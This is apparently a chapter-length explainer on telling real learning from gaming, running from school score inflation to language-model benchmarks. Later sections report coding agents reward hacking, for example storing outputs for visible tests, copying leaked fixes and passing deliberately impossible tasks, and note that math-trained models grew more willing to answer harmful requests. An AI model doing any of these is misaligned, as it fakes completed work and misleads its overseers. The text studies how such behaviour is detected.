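A model that fails far from training may have been gaming the training task, or it may have learned the task and not recognised that the new case calls for it. To tell these apart, the tester can run each far case a second time with a hint that a familiar method applies. The hint should be as vague as Gick and Holyoak's, which didn't identify the helpful story or explain how it connected to the problem, because a detailed hint would teach the method.

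### What reinforcement learning carries over

Training might transfer further in language models than in people, or less far. Researchers usually study this by training a model on one subject, most often mathematics, and testing it on others. Many also compare reinforcement learning (RL) with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce written solutions.

Three studies started from the same open model, Qwen3-14B-Base, and trained it only on mathematics. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li et al., 2025) and *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang et al., 2026) used both reinforcement learning (RL) and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), while *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang et al., 2026) used only SFT. The RL runs rewarded correct final answers, and the SFT runs used solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B.

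The table shows percentage scores before and after training. AIME is a mathematics competition. The other tests cover programming (LiveCodeBench), graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond), planning (ACPBench), following explicit instructions (IFEval) and spotting invented facts (HaluEval).

| Test | RL, Huan and colleagues | RL, Cheng and colleagues | SFT, Huan and colleagues | SFT, Cheng and colleagues | SFT, Ren and colleagues |
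|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 → 55.7 | 14.3 → 33.1 | 13.0 → 52.0 | 14.3 → 63.0 | 14.7 → 66.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 → 40.6 | 29.4 → 35.3 | 29.7 → 21.9 | 29.4 → 18.8 | 37.5 → 55.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 | 42.6 → 55.9 | 42.4 → 56.1 | 44.1 → 63.3 |
| ACPBench | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 | 10.7 → 68.6 | 54.3 → 61.8 | – |
| IFEval | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.2 → 42.3 | 66.2 → 22.0 | 64.2 → 68.9 |
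| HaluEval | 35.7 → 40.7 | 35.8 → 29.1 | 35.7 → 2.3 | 35.8 → 0.0 | 54.7 → 72.8 |

SFT looked narrow and destructive in the first two studies but improved everything in the third. One difference is how long the training lasted. Ren and colleagues trained on their 20,480 solutions for eight passes, whereas Cheng and colleagues trained on theirs for one and a half. When Ren and colleagues tested their model after a single pass, they too found limited gains outside mathematics and some losses. Several scores fell early in training, then recovered and ended above where they had started. Testing too early can therefore make unfinished learning look like narrow learning, much as Bransford and Schwartz said of studies on people. Training too hard for too long can also do harm, as scores dropped again on most tests with sixteen passes and larger adjustments at each step.

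Some of these numbers probably reflect the format of the answers, as in the earlier comparison of strict and lenient marking. The untrained model scored 10.7 on ACPBench in one study and 54.3 in the other, yet the two RL models finished within a point of each other. HaluEval asks for a yes or a no, and guessing would get about half right, so scores of 0.0 and 2.3 there suggest that the marking program could find no usable answer. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), the base model scored 13 percent on a standard mathematics test, largely because it ignored the answer template. SFT taught it the template and raised the score to 55 percent, and RL then raised it to 65 percent.

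Huan and colleagues also measured carry-over with a single number:

Transferability Index = 100 × average relative gain on other tests ÷ average relative gain on mathematics

The relative gain is the change in a score divided by the starting score, so one test with a very low starting score can dominate the average. On the four reasoning tests outside mathematics, the RL model's average relative gain was about 148 percent, but it was about 26 percent without ACPBench. Among the more than twenty published models that Huan and colleagues compared, the index is higher for RL models, but it combines so many different changes that it has the problem Barnett and Ceci described.

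The comparison between RL and SFT may also be unfair because RL gets more data. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that their RL run learned from eight attempts at each problem, while SFT got one solution. On the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, RL on mathematics raised the average over twelve other tests from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT did worse with one solution per problem. It did as well as RL when given about 138,000 solutions, the same as the number of RL attempts, even though about 98,000 of those solutions had wrong final answers. SFT on a mixture of solutions from two models beat RL, but nine tenths of the mixture came from a model already trained with RL, so this doesn't show that SFT could have beaten RL without such a model. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) also attributes much of SFT's poor record to restricted training data.

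RL can harm other abilities too. Cheng and colleagues trained Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same mathematics problems. Qwen improved on eight of the fourteen tests outside mathematics, and Gemma improved on four. On a test of using software tools, Qwen's score fell from 30.9 to 22.7, while Gemma's rose from 43.3 to 52.6.

To explain this, Cheng and colleagues use a simplified model in which a language model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. RL favours the strategies that worked on the most closely related training problems. On a new problem, the trained model chooses among the favoured strategies in the same proportions as before. Its chance of choosing one that works is

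P(works) = P₀(favoured and works) ÷ P₀(favoured),

where P₀ is the probability before training. Suppose a model used strategy A 30 percent of the time, B 20 percent and C 50 percent, and that A and C work on the new problem. It started with an 80 percent chance of choosing well. If mathematics training favours A and B, the chance falls to 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 60 percent. A model that began with different habits would get a different result from identical training. This resembles Thorndike and Woodworth's theory with strategies as the shared elements, except that the learner's earlier preferences also matter.

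Their evidence for the shift in strategies comes from using another language model to sort Qwen's solutions to 240 questions by method. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL. Still, 12.7 percent of the trained model's responses used a method that had not appeared in sixteen tries before training, so RL had not simply narrowed the model's range of methods.

### Distance without a map

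Across these studies, gains generally shrink as the test gets further from the training task. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), RL on mathematics steadily improved results on unseen mathematics, helped only slightly with code and science, and made larger models worse at logic puzzles. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) compared existing models trained by RL on mathematics, code or both. The models gained an average of 11.08 percent on mathematics and 5.82 percent on code, and lost 0.27 percent on tasks that depend on specialist knowledge.

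But the distance between two subjects can depend on which one the model was trained on. In the same comparison, models trained on knowledge-heavy subjects gained 21.40 percent on mathematics. *When Domains Interact* (2026) found that training on any of four subjects improved mathematics scores, while scores on logic and puzzles improved mainly after training on logic and puzzles. Researchers also disagree about how well training on mathematics transfers to other subjects. Mathematics was the strongest source of transfer in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) and among the weakest in *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026). The two papers used different sets of subjects, so both could be right.

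The map is so irregular partly because RL often brings out abilities a model already has. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that mathematics, code and science gain most from training on other subjects, and attributes this to how much of them the model saw in pretraining, the earlier stage of learning from large amounts of text. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), RL on ordinary chat prompts, scored by a reward model, improved mathematics almost as much as RL on mathematics did, so neither kind of training can have taught the model much mathematics. Outsiders rarely know what was in the pretraining data, so a subject that looks far from the RL problems may be very familiar to the model.

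A general habit can also carry over. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on worked solutions to Countdown, a toy arithmetic game. Its score rose from 37.5 to 43.8 on LiveCodeBench and from 44.1 to 53.0 on GPQA-Diamond. They suggest that the model had picked up the habit of checking its work and backtracking. Weaker models given the same kind of training tended to write longer responses without the benefit. Training on long mathematical reasoning also made models more willing to answer harmful requests, sometimes after reasoning that the answer was "for educational purposes".

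A gain or loss on a distant subject therefore doesn't show whether a model learned the intended task or was gaming. The models in these experiments are small by the standards of late 2026, and larger ones may carry over more of what they learn. How far training carries over also depends on the starting model, which is a reason not to assume a typical distance.

### Choosing the distances

No standard specifies how far from its training a model should be able to transfer, so the tester has to measure it. The safest approach is to change one dimension at a time, in graded steps, and to record beforehand the score each rival explanation predicts at every step.

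Three things could explain the coding agent's high training score. It may find and fix the cause of a bug, remember fixes from its training projects, or just edit whichever line the error message names. The table below shows, with invented numbers, the percentage of bugs a tester might predict the agent would fix under each explanation. In the first four rows, the error message names the faulty line.

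| Test | Fixes the cause | Remembers old fixes | Edits the named line |
|---|---|---|---|
| New bugs in training projects | 80 | 60 | 80 |
| New Python projects | 75 | 20 | 75 |
| JavaScript projects | 60 | 10 | 60 |
| Circuit-design code | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| New Python projects, cause one function away from the named line | 70 | 20 | 8 |
| New Python projects, cause three functions away | 60 | 20 | 5 |
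| New Python projects, cause six functions away | 35 | 15 | 5 |

Testing on new projects separates remembering from the other two explanations. Changing the programming language, even to a very different one, doesn't separate fixing the cause from editing the line named in the error message, because the shortcut still works. To separate those two, the tester has to stay with Python and move the cause away from the named line. One function away is enough. At six functions away the result is less clear, because an agent that does look for causes would often fail too. The most useful distance is usually moderate, far enough that the shortcut fails but close enough that a model that learned the intended task should still succeed.

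Each step needs enough cases to tell the curves apart. With 100 independent bugs and a true success rate of 70 percent, the measured rate typically varies by about 5 points from sample to sample. That is precise enough to distinguish predictions of 70 and 8 percent, but not to reliably distinguish 70 and 62.

A sudden drop at one step suggests that something the agent relied on has disappeared, while a gradual decline looks more like increasing difficulty. The missing thing may be a proxy, but it may also be a tool that even a perfect bug-fixer would need. The tester should therefore check that someone can solve the cases with what is available.

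Changing one dimension at a time also misses failures that occur only when several change together. An agent may handle a new language and new tools separately but fail when it meets both, so the tester should add a few combined cases after measuring each dimension separately. If the measured curve matches none of the predictions, the model may have learned something the tester hadn't listed.

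## Changing the details that should not matter

A tester can also keep the task the same and change only details that should make no difference to someone who can do it, such as the names in a word problem or the direction of a line on a graph. If the score falls, the learner was probably relying on those details.

Most of what researchers know about such tests comes from schools. When officials judge schools and teachers by a test, scores often rise more than students' mastery of the subject does. Researchers call this *score inflation*, and it is the best-studied case of people gaming a measure.

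### Two tests of one subject

Researchers usually look for score inflation by comparing gains on the high-stakes test, which carries rewards and penalties, with gains on another test of the same subject that few people prepare for. In the United States, the other test is usually the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal programme that tests samples of students and gives no scores for individual students or schools.

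In the 1990s, Kentucky rewarded or penalised schools largely according to changes in their scores on a state test called KIRIS. The test drew partly on NAEP's framework and included performance tasks, which policymakers hoped would prevent the narrow drilling that multiple-choice tests had encouraged. *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (Koretz and Barron, 1999) found large gains in fourth-grade reading between 1992 and 1994 that did not appear on NAEP. *Testing Expert Sees 'Illusions of Progress' Under NCLB* (Cech, 2008) reports that the NAEP scores fell slightly. In mathematics, Kentucky's NAEP gains were about a quarter the size of its KIRIS gains and no better than those of other states.

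Kentucky's teachers similarly attributed the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge or skills (*Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996).

Texas used its state test, TAAS, to decide who could graduate from high school and to evaluate teachers and principals. Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, measured gains in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely students' scores are spread. From 1994 to 1998, fourth-grade reading scores rose by 0.13 standard deviations on NAEP for white students and 0.15 for students of colour. On TAAS they rose by between 0.31 and 0.49, depending on the group. Some of the progress was real. Fourth-grade mathematics scores on NAEP rose by 0.25 to 0.43 over a different four-year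 period, well ahead of the national trend, but the gains on TAAS were much larger.

Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the students took TAAS. The table shows correlations, which are 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Tests compared | Across students | Across school averages |
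|---|---|---|
| TAAS mathematics and open-ended mathematics | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| Open-ended mathematics and multiple-choice science | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| TAAS mathematics and TAAS reading | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Students who did well on one mathematics test tended to do well on the other, but schools' average scores on TAAS were almost unrelated to their averages on the other test. One would expect this if schools differed a lot in how much they prepared students for TAAS. Klein and colleagues were reluctant to generalise from 20 schools that they had not chosen to represent the state.

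Smaller gaps between state tests and NAEP have continued since then. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) estimates that between 2009 and 2024, excluding the pandemic years, state scores rose by about 0.05 standard deviations more than NAEP scores in each two-year period. It also estimates that only about half of the variation in states' two-year NAEP trends was real, with the rest due to error. An average gap over many states and years is therefore stronger evidence than a gap in one state over two years, which may mean little.

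Scores on two tests can also diverge because the tests cover different skills. *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* (Jacob, 2007) compared individual questions on TAAS and NAEP. Differences in skills and question formats explained the extra TAAS gains for fourth graders, but not for eighth graders. But if the fourth graders improved mainly at the skills and formats that TAAS favoured, their scores may still have been inflated, depending on what people took them to mean.

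### What the test weighs and what people want to know

*Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) sets out a framework for deciding this. It treats a test as a collection of *performance elements*, meaning anything in a student's performance that affects the score or matters to the conclusions people draw from it. Solving a linear equation is one element, and being used to multiple-choice questions is another.

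Let π₁, π₂ and so on stand for how well a student performs on each element. The score is some function of them, ζ = f(π₁, π₂, …). The *test weight* of element *i* is the partial derivative

λᵢ = ∂ζ ÷ ∂πᵢ,

which is how fast the score changes when performance on that element improves and everything else stays the same. Each element also has an *inference weight*, its importance to what people want to learn from the score. Koretz and Béguin acknowledge that people usually specify inference weights only vaguely.

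Suppose a subject has five equally important topics, and a test covers two of them equally. The test weights are 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 and 0, while every inference weight is 0.2. A class drills the two tested topics and gains 20 points on each:

- gain in score = 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 20 = 20 points;
- gain in mastery = 0.2 × 20 + 0.2 × 20 = 8 points.

The other 12 points are inflation, even though the students did learn the two topics. If the drilling took time from the other three topics and performance on each fell by 5 points, mastery would rise by only 5 points, but the score would still rise by 20.

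Leaving topics out of a test does little harm when nobody prepares for it, because students who are good at some topics tend to be good at the others. Koretz (Education Week, 2008) compares a test to a political poll, which also uses a small sample to represent a large population. The sample stops being representative once teachers have a reason to concentrate on it, even if every question covers important material.

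Koretz and Béguin call this shift of effort towards tested material *reallocation*. They distinguish it from *coaching*, teaching details of the test that don't matter to the conclusions people draw from it. Their example comes from a preparation book for Massachusetts's tenth-grade test. Questions on Pythagoras's theorem generally had whole-number answers, so the book advised students to learn the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13. A student who relies on these ratios can find the longest side of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 and 12, but not of one with short sides of 4 and 6.

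After reallocation, the results for each tested topic can still be accurate even though the total is misleading, but coaching makes the topic results misleading too. If tricks like this one produced half of the class's 20-point gain on each tested topic, the class's mastery of the subject would rise by only 4 points.

### Audit items

An *audit item* measures the same ability as the ordinary questions but lacks the predictable features that preparation could exploit. Koretz and Béguin propose *content audit items* to detect reallocation and *style audit items* to detect coaching. Content audit items cover important material that the ordinary questions leave out, such as one of the three untested topics. Style audit items cover the same material as the ordinary questions in an unfamiliar form, such as the question about the triangle with sides of 4 and 6.

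To write transfer tests, a tester has to decide what the score should measure, then compare several years of questions and marking guides to find what recurs. Test-preparation books help because they list the patterns that teachers are likely to know. Omissions are harder to spot than repetitions because the tester has to think of everything that could have been on the test.

Koretz and Béguin propose putting audit items in the main test, so that the same students answer both kinds of question in one sitting. If the audit items are there from the first year, the tester can measure how much harder they are before anyone has had time to prepare. Suppose students get 60 percent of ordinary questions and 50 percent of audit items right in the first year, and 80 and 58 percent a few years later. Scores rose 20 points on the ordinary questions and 8 on the audit items, which suggests about 12 points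 of inflation. The later results alone would not show how much of the 22-point gap was there from the start.

Subtracting percentages is only approximate, because going from 60 to 80 percent may take more or less improvement than going from 50 to 70. Koretz and Béguin therefore use a standard model for the probability that a student answers a question correctly:

P(correct) = γ + (1 − γ) × exp(α(θ − β)) ÷ (1 + exp(α(θ − β)))

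Here θ is the student's proficiency, β the question's difficulty, α how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker students, and γ the chance of guessing correctly. If there is no guessing and α is the same for audit and ordinary questions, a student who rises from 50 to 58 percent on audit questions should rise from 60 to about 67 percent on ordinary ones. A rise to 80 percent on ordinary questions is more than the student's proficiency can explain, so those questions must have become easier.

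Including audit items from the beginning also has disadvantages. The tester doesn't yet know which patterns will recur or which ones teachers will exploit, and teachers can study the audit items too. Rotating several sets of audit items reduces this second risk. If the tester adds audit items later, they can design them to detect known tricks, but they will have no baseline from before test preparation began. The test's own scale can't provide that baseline, because testing programmes usually compare years by repeating some questions. If teachers have coached students on those questions, the effects of coaching will show up on the scale as learning.

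Without an early measurement, the tester can still check whether the gap between ordinary and audit items is larger in schools that had more reason to prepare narrowly. Koretz and Barron made a similar comparison in Kentucky, using new and reused questions. In three of four mathematics comparisons, new questions were modestly harder relative to reused ones in schools with larger gains, but there was no such pattern in reading. The new questions resembled the old ones, so coaching may have helped with both and hidden some of the inflation.

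*Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) reports the first three trials of purpose-built audit items, on mathematics tests in three grades where earlier work had already documented inflation. The gap between ordinary and audit items was often related to factors that earlier research had linked to test preparation, such as school poverty and scoring just below the "Proficient" mark the year before. But several comparisons found nothing. These null results show that effective audit items are difficult to write, even when inflation is already known to exist. They don't show that scores were accurate, because the trials were strongly biased against detecting inflation.

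### Cheating and low effort

Richard Phelps, a critic of this research, concludes that lax test security inflates scores whatever the stakes. *The Source of Lake Wobegon* (Phelps, 2010) re-examines reports from the late 1980s by John Cannell, a physician who found that students in every state were scoring above the national average on elementary school tests. Schools could buy these tests, look at the questions beforehand, allow extra time, use the same version for years and mark the answers themselves. By today's definitions, all but one of the tests had low stakes.

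Cannell's results show that scores can become inflated without high stakes, but they don't rule out an effect from narrow preparation, which Kentucky's teachers reported. In Texas, teachers gave TAAS to their own students, so cheating could account for some of the gains. Audit items often can't show whether leaked answers or coaching caused a gain, because both raise scores on ordinary questions more than on audit items. A gap between the two kinds of items is evidence that the score is inflated, but finding the cause takes other evidence, such as records of who saw the questions.

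*Dan Koretz's Big Con*, an article in the Nonpartisan Education Review, makes a different objection. It argues that most tests based on state standards cover their whole subject because their developers write at least one question for every standard. But one question can leave most of a standard untested. Koretz and Béguin point out that test writers can represent most standards in many ways, and that a test might keep using graphs with positive slopes even if the standard covers all straight lines.

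Students may also try less hard on a test that has no consequences for them. This is a serious problem for comparing scores in a single year, but less so for comparing gains. If low effort lowers students' NAEP scores by 10 points every time, their gain is the same as it would have been with full effort. Low effort distorts the gain only if the amount of effort changes over the years. Putting audit items in the main test largely avoids the problem, although students may still skip a question that looks harder, such as one that needs a written answer instead of a multiple-choice one.

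### Changing problems for language models

AI developers compete on *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of questions with published scores. Training can fit a model to a benchmark much as teaching can fit a class to a state test. For example, every answer on AIME, a mathematics competition, is a whole number from 0 to 999. Training on many such problems could teach a model to round or discard fractions, which would be coaching. Training only on problems with a single numerical answer, when the designers also want proofs, would be closer to reallocation. A model may also have seen the benchmark's own questions in its training data, which is a problem for baselines.

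The most direct check is to write new problems of the same kind and difficulty. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a new set of problems that imitated GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school word problems. Some models scored up to 8 percent lower on the new problems, and the gap tended to be larger for models more likely to reproduce GSM8K's questions word for word. The leading models of the time showed little or no gap.

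A method that takes less work is to turn old problems into templates and change the names and numbers. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues did this with 100 GSM8K problems and found that changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. They also added relevant-sounding clauses that didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such clauses lowered scores by up to 65 percent. That figure applies to models that are now old, but the method still works on newer ones.

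Huang, Guo and colleagues tested stronger models on harder problems in *MATH-Perturb* (2025). They edited 279 competition problems in two ways. The simple edits left the original solution method usable, while the hard edits kept the wording similar but made that method fail. On the hard versions, accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points for OpenAI's o1-mini and 13 for Google's gemini-2.0-flash-thinking. Some errors came from applying the familiar method without checking whether it still fitted, as Luchins's students did with their jars.

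SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real bugs in well-known Python projects. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam gave models a bug's description but none of the code, and asked which file needed fixing. The highest accuracy was 76 percent on the benchmark and 53 percent on projects outside it. This suggests that models remembered something about the benchmark's projects, but not necessarily the fixes, since a programmer who knows a project well could also guess the right file. A tester could check whether an agent can repair bugs without such memories by renaming files and functions consistently throughout a project, without changing the bug or the program's behaviour. Hidden tests for code are a separate check, because they change the grader instead of the problem.

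### Right answers from unintended rules

Audit items reveal a shortcut only when the change makes the shortcut fail. Another approach is to ask the model what rule it used. Beger, Yi and colleagues did this in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), using puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The researchers marked both the resulting grid and the model's stated rule.

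When the models received the grids as text, some matched people's accuracy, but their rules relied on surface features more often than people's did. For example, suppose the intended rule is "keep the largest shape", and a model receives each colour as a number. If the largest shape has the highest colour number in every example, "keep the shape with the highest number" also gives the right grid. When the models received images instead, their accuracy fell sharply, yet many of their rules still captured the intended idea. Judging the models by accuracy alone would therefore overestimate how well they understood the task from text and underestimate how well they understood it from images.

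A model's stated rule gives the tester a specific proxy to test, but it does not prove how the model reached its answer, because the model may produce the explanation separately. In the invented puzzle, the tester would next make a grid in which the largest shape has a low number. If the model wrongly keeps the shape that its stated rule selects, the explanation was probably accurate. If it keeps the largest shape, it was probably not using that rule.

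### When the audit item is harder

The most common mistake with audit items is to change the difficulty along with the detail. A lower score then has two possible causes, and the tester can't tell how much each contributed.

| Change | What a lower score may show | How the change may add difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| New numbers | The model remembers answers | Larger numbers or fractions need more calculation |
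| Newly written problems | The model fits the old benchmark | The writers misjudged the difficulty |
| An irrelevant clause | The model uses every number it sees | A careful reader may think the clause matters |
| Similar wording, different method | The model applies a method without checking | The new method is harder |
| Renamed files and functions | The model remembers the project | The new names give less information |

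*SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), by Deng, Da and colleagues, shows how much difficulty could affect scores. It is a set of software tasks designed to reduce the chance that models had trained on them. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved about 23 percent of them, compared with about 75 percent on the older SWE-bench Verified. But the new tasks were also meant to be much harder, often needing changes to several files and hours or days of a professional's time, so the 52-point difference can't be treated as inflation of the older score.

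The wrong answers can help distinguish between the explanations. If the extra clause about small kiwis only made the problem harder, a model's mistakes should vary. A model that subtracted every number that looked as if it should be subtracted would answer 185. The tester should choose numbers so that an ordinary slip is unlikely to produce the same answer as the shortcut.

A tester can also compare the gap before and after training, as in the school example, or ask people to solve both versions. Human results are only a rough guide, because a change that is trivial for people may be hard for a model. If every variable in a program is renamed, for instance, the model's tokenizer could split the new names into unfamiliar pieces.

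An audit item can also fail by keeping the feature that the learner exploits. Changing a right triangle's sides from 3, 4 and 5 to 6, 8 and 10 makes the problem look new, but a student who memorised the ratio can still answer without knowing Pythagoras' theorem. Good results on any number of such items would not show that the student knows the theorem.

Where possible, the tester can make the audit item easier than the original, so that added difficulty can't explain a failure. Luchins's extinction problem needed only one subtraction, yet many heavily drilled students failed it. To test whether a model has memorised a word problem, the tester can keep the wording and use smaller numbers, or remove a step, and see whether the model still gives the old answer.

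## Changing the grader

A tester can expose tricks that work on the marking by keeping the task and changing the grader. For example, a model might write code that makes software tests report success whatever the code computes. Audit items, which change the question but keep the marking the same, would not reveal this trick because it works on familiar and unfamiliar questions alike.

The tester can add *hidden tests*, which check the intended task and were not used in the training reward. The tester can also fix the flaws in the training grader, introduce a new flaw, or remove the grader and judge the work another way. The table shows what to expect from three models with equally high training scores.

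| Change | Learned the intended task | Learned one trick | Learned to exploit graders in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Passes the old and the hidden tests | Passes the old tests, fails the hidden ones | The same, unless it can find a leaked solution |
| Repaired grader | Passes | Repeats the trick and fails | Looks for another flaw and, if it finds none, does the task as well as it can |
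| New flaw | Does the task and ignores the flaw | Repeats the old trick, which fails | Finds the new flaw and uses it |
| No grader | Does the task | May repeat the trick out of habit | Has nothing to exploit, and may or may not do the task |

Hidden tests can show that a model was gaming the grader, but not whether it learned one exploit or many. Planting a new flaw in the grader can show whether it learned more than one. Removing the grader gives the least clear result, because a model that exploits graders well may also be able to do the task, and may do it when there is nothing to exploit.

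### Visible and hidden tests

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks. The smallest reference solution has about 1,500 lines of code and the largest, an operating system kernel, about 110,000. The agents could run a set of visible tests while they worked, each of which checked one feature. The hidden tests combined the same features. For a database, one visible test might check that it can join two tables and another that it can group rows, while a hidden test would need both in one query. Zhao and colleagues then calculated

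gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden ones varied widely. Anthropic's Claude Code had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points between its visible and hidden scores. The largest gap for any agent was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Stronger models tended to have smaller gaps.

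Zhao and colleagues treat the gap as a measure of *reward hacking*, the usual term in AI research for gaming. But the gap had very different causes in two of their cases. In one, OpenAI's Codex was asked to write a compiler and produced a table of stored outputs for the visible test programs. The table passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier version from the same run was a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The search program that managed the run kept whichever version scored highest on the visible tests, so it kept the table.

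In the other case, an agent wrote a database that passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones. Each feature worked alone, but the features did not share the information they needed to work together. Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits like the compiler were rare, while unfinished systems like the database were common.

A large gap can therefore come from honest but buggy work. SpecBench's hidden tests also differ from the visible ones in two ways: the agent can't see them, and they combine features. A reference solution passes all the hidden tests, so they are fair, but they may still be harder than the visible ones. When Zhao and colleagues let agents see tests that combined features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 to 9 points, but on the compiler task it grew by 25 points.

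A third set of tests, hidden but checking one feature at a time like the visible ones, would help to separate the causes. A table of stored outputs would fail these tests too, while the unfinished database should pass most of them. The failures also look different, because a bug usually affects one kind of input and stored answers fail on almost any new input.

### Telling gaming from an honest bug

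In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) designed a task where honest mistakes can't be counted as gaming. The model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It can edit two files, one containing the puzzle and the other containing the program that checks the answer. A separate program, which the model can't edit, checks the expression against the original puzzle. If the editable checker accepts an expression that the separate program rejects, the model must have changed the puzzle or the checker, because an honest wrong answer fails both checks.

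Ordinary coding problems don't allow this. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an experiment that measured how often solutions passed a flawed checker but failed a secure one. Many that did were honest attempts with bugs that the flawed checker didn't test for.

Khalifa and colleagues therefore had a language model read each solution to the ordinary problems. It flagged code as gaming if the code copied values from the visible tests or returned a fixed answer, but not just for failing the hidden tests. The model's agreement with human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.60 and 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

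Such judges are less reliable on long tasks. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models as judges on 5,021 examples from earlier datasets. The best were right about 93 percent of the time. But the four strongest judges that covered every dataset were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on records of agents using tools over many steps than on the other examples. The datasets differed in other ways too, so length may not be the cause.

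Hidden tests can also miss gaming. Many coding tasks come from real projects, which the tester resets to a point before a bug fix. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) points out that the later history may still be in the copy the agent receives. An agent that finds the official fix there and copies it will pass every hidden test. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models did this in training and on SWE-bench Verified. Hidden tests check whether the code works, so if the intended task is to work out the fix, the tester also needs a record of what the agent did.

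*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) makes that record easier to read by planting a solution, or a copy of the tests, where the agent can find it. The tester then checks whether the agent opened the planted files. An agent that exploits any other weakness counts as honest, so the measured rate of cheating is a minimum.

### Tasks that honest work can't pass

A tester can avoid the problem of honest bugs by making the grader wrong. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests in two coding benchmarks so that they contradicted the written instructions. They made one version in which a single test requires a wrong answer and another in which two tests require different answers to the same question. They told the agents to follow the instructions over the tests, so any agent that passed had broken the instructions.

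OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the tasks from real software projects when one test was wrong, and 54 percent when two tests conflicted. On short programming problems with one wrong test, it passed 2.9 percent.

How often models game impossible tasks depends heavily on the prompt. The table shows the rates with and without a strong warning. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview come from *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview. Anthropic used its own tasks, so those rates aren't comparable with the others.

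| Model | Tasks | Weaker warning or none | Stronger warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Short problems, conflicting tests | 92% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | Real projects, conflicting tests | 66% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Real projects, conflicting tests | 55% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's impossible coding problems | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's impossible coding problems | 37.5% | 20% |

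The effect may partly arise because a weak prompt leaves the intended task unclear. The loosest prompt in ImpossibleBench told the agent both to follow the specification and to pass all the tests, and a model might reasonably decide that the tests mattered more. But GPT-5 still had cheating rates above 85 percent on the short problems with a prompt that left out the demand to pass the tests.

Letting GPT-5 report a faulty task and stop also cut its gaming rate on real projects with conflicting tests from 54 to 9 percent. The same option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. An impossible task thus measures what a model does when honest work can't succeed. A model that games such tasks may still do solvable ones honestly, so the tester needs ordinary tasks as well.

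### Changing the grader during training

The experiments so far tested finished models. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) followed a model while it learned to game the grader, then changed the grader and kept training. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, an open model for writing code. It saw a programming problem but not the tests, and nobody told it that the tests were flawed.

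Two graders scored each program. The *proxy reward*, R, was the share of tests passed in an incomplete set with three known flaws. One let a program fake a match between its answer and the right one, another let it quit before the tests could fail, and the third let it alter the report of the results. Training used only this reward. The *gold reward*, R*, was the share passed in a complete set of tests, which measured the intended task. A program counted as a hack if

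R ≥ 0.8 and R* < 0.1.

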